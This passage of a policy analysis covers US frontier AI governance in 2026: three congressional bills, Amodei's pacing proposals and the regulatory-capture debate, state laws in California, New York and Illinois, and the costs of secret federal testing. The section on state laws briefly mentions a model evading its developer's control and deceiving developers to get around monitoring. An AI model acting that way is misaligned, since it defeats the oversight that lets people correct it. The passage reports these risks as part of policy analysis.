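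The partisan meaning of AI ethics explains why Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, and it predicts that testing will survive if officials describe it as security. Yet 18 months later the White House published company pledges to monitor "model safety". Either "safety" had lost its association with Democrats or the association had never been as strong as it was for "equity". In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly pressed for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026) presented their cooperation as unusual in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Frontier safety could still become partisan, for instance if Republicans came to see it as Anthropic's cause.

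### Three bills

A statute would change the outlook more than anything else, but Congress has been slow to pass one. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

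The proposals had become much stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
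| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet federal standards |
| Use inside the company | No comparable test | No comparable test | Test required first |
| Speed of development | No limits | No limits | CAISI may set limits |

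Hashim and colleagues remark that Schiff's licensing system would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. This is a fair description of June 2026, but a statute would still matter to companies, because they could read the standard in advance and a later president could not drop the whole system with a letter.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. If injured people could sue on that basis, the law would have the protection that kept Mobley's case alive after the employment commission lost interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about another blueprint for frontier rules, in which liability would give the other obligations consequences. It also warns that a pre-release testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI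 has the staff and tools to keep up. A president who disliked such a law could weaken it by leaving CAISI understaffed.

None of the three bills is close to passing. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves Maloy as the only Republican on any of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could veto a bill he opposes. Sponsors may do better by attaching a narrow testing requirement to a defence bill, as supporters of the investment limits did with theirs.

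### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Much of the pressure for a law comes from Anthropic, a company the law would regulate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported state transparency laws in 2025. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with technical tests for frontier models. In September he called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

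His more detailed November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, said the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

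Writers on the left share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Unlike Sacks, who uses the conflict of interest to argue against Amodei's law, Karpf and Noah use it to argue that someone else should write one.

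The charge has some merit. Testing and paperwork cost a trillion-dollar company relatively little, and a pause can preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. But a rule that applied only to the largest developers would spare most possible competitors, and Amodei is asking for a formal version of a power that had already been used to take his own best models offline. The text of a bill would be better evidence than his motives, because it would show how large a company must be before the duties apply, who chooses the auditors, and whether a newcomer could meet the same test.

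Sacks's complaint applies at least as well to the system Trump built. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the August framework covered or how to become a trusted partner. The companies at the White House meeting did know. Small developers who have not seen the framework cannot comment on it as they could on a bill.

If large developers did shape the frontier-safety rules to suit themselves, they would have a reason to defend those rules against the next president. The industry influence that made the rules worse would then also help them last.

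### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have passed frontier-safety laws, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

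New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

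These laws count against the split reading because they cover more than the threats that interest the military. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and developers may have to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring. The laws also deal mostly with publication, which federal officials have avoided. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

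These duties are set by state law, so they should outlast any change in the White House. Each law comes from a single state, but a company that publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law effectively publishes it for everyone.

Congress could still override state frontier-safety laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock considered the draft the best federal frontier framework yet but judged it harmful overall because of that suspension. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The Justice Department could also challenge frontier laws in court, as it did Colorado's discrimination law, though the equal-protection argument it used there would be hard to apply to a duty to report dangerous incidents.

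State enforcement is the less visible weakness. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking it. A developer whose published framework is vague may face no consequences unless a state official has the time and expertise to object.

### What security language costs

Describing frontier safety as a security matter probably helped it return under Trump, but it also moved decisions to people who work in secret. The president ordered that the tests under Order 14409 be classified, along with the threshold they determine. The framework is unclassified, but officials kept it private. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White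 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test would help developers train a model to pass it, and details of what a model can do might help attackers. The NSA also knows more about serious hacking than any civilian agency. These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria for trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

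Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would make the tests public. Biden's arrangements were not very open either, since the 2024 company agreements had no provision for publishing results. But Americans could read and object to his reporting threshold and BIS's proposed rule.

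The scope has also narrowed. Biden set a separate, lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, whereas Order 14409 would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen if it was poor at hacking. CAISI can still test such a model if the developer agrees, and the Super Intelligence Force's study may lead to more. The 30-day review comes just before release, so it also does little about models that a company uses internally for months to write code or help build their successors.

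The framework's exemption for open models shows the problem most clearly, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The framework does cover closed models, which a developer can withdraw if officials find a flaw after release, as Anthropic did in June. Officials may have accepted the exemption because they want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. That is a reasonable aim, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

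Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the policy has survived. Suppose a president in 2029 thought testing was a waste of time but wanted to avoid criticism for revoking Order 14409. The NSA's director could raise the classified threshold until almost no model met it. The order would remain in force, companies would have no reason to complain, and the public would have no way to know that the reviews had stopped.
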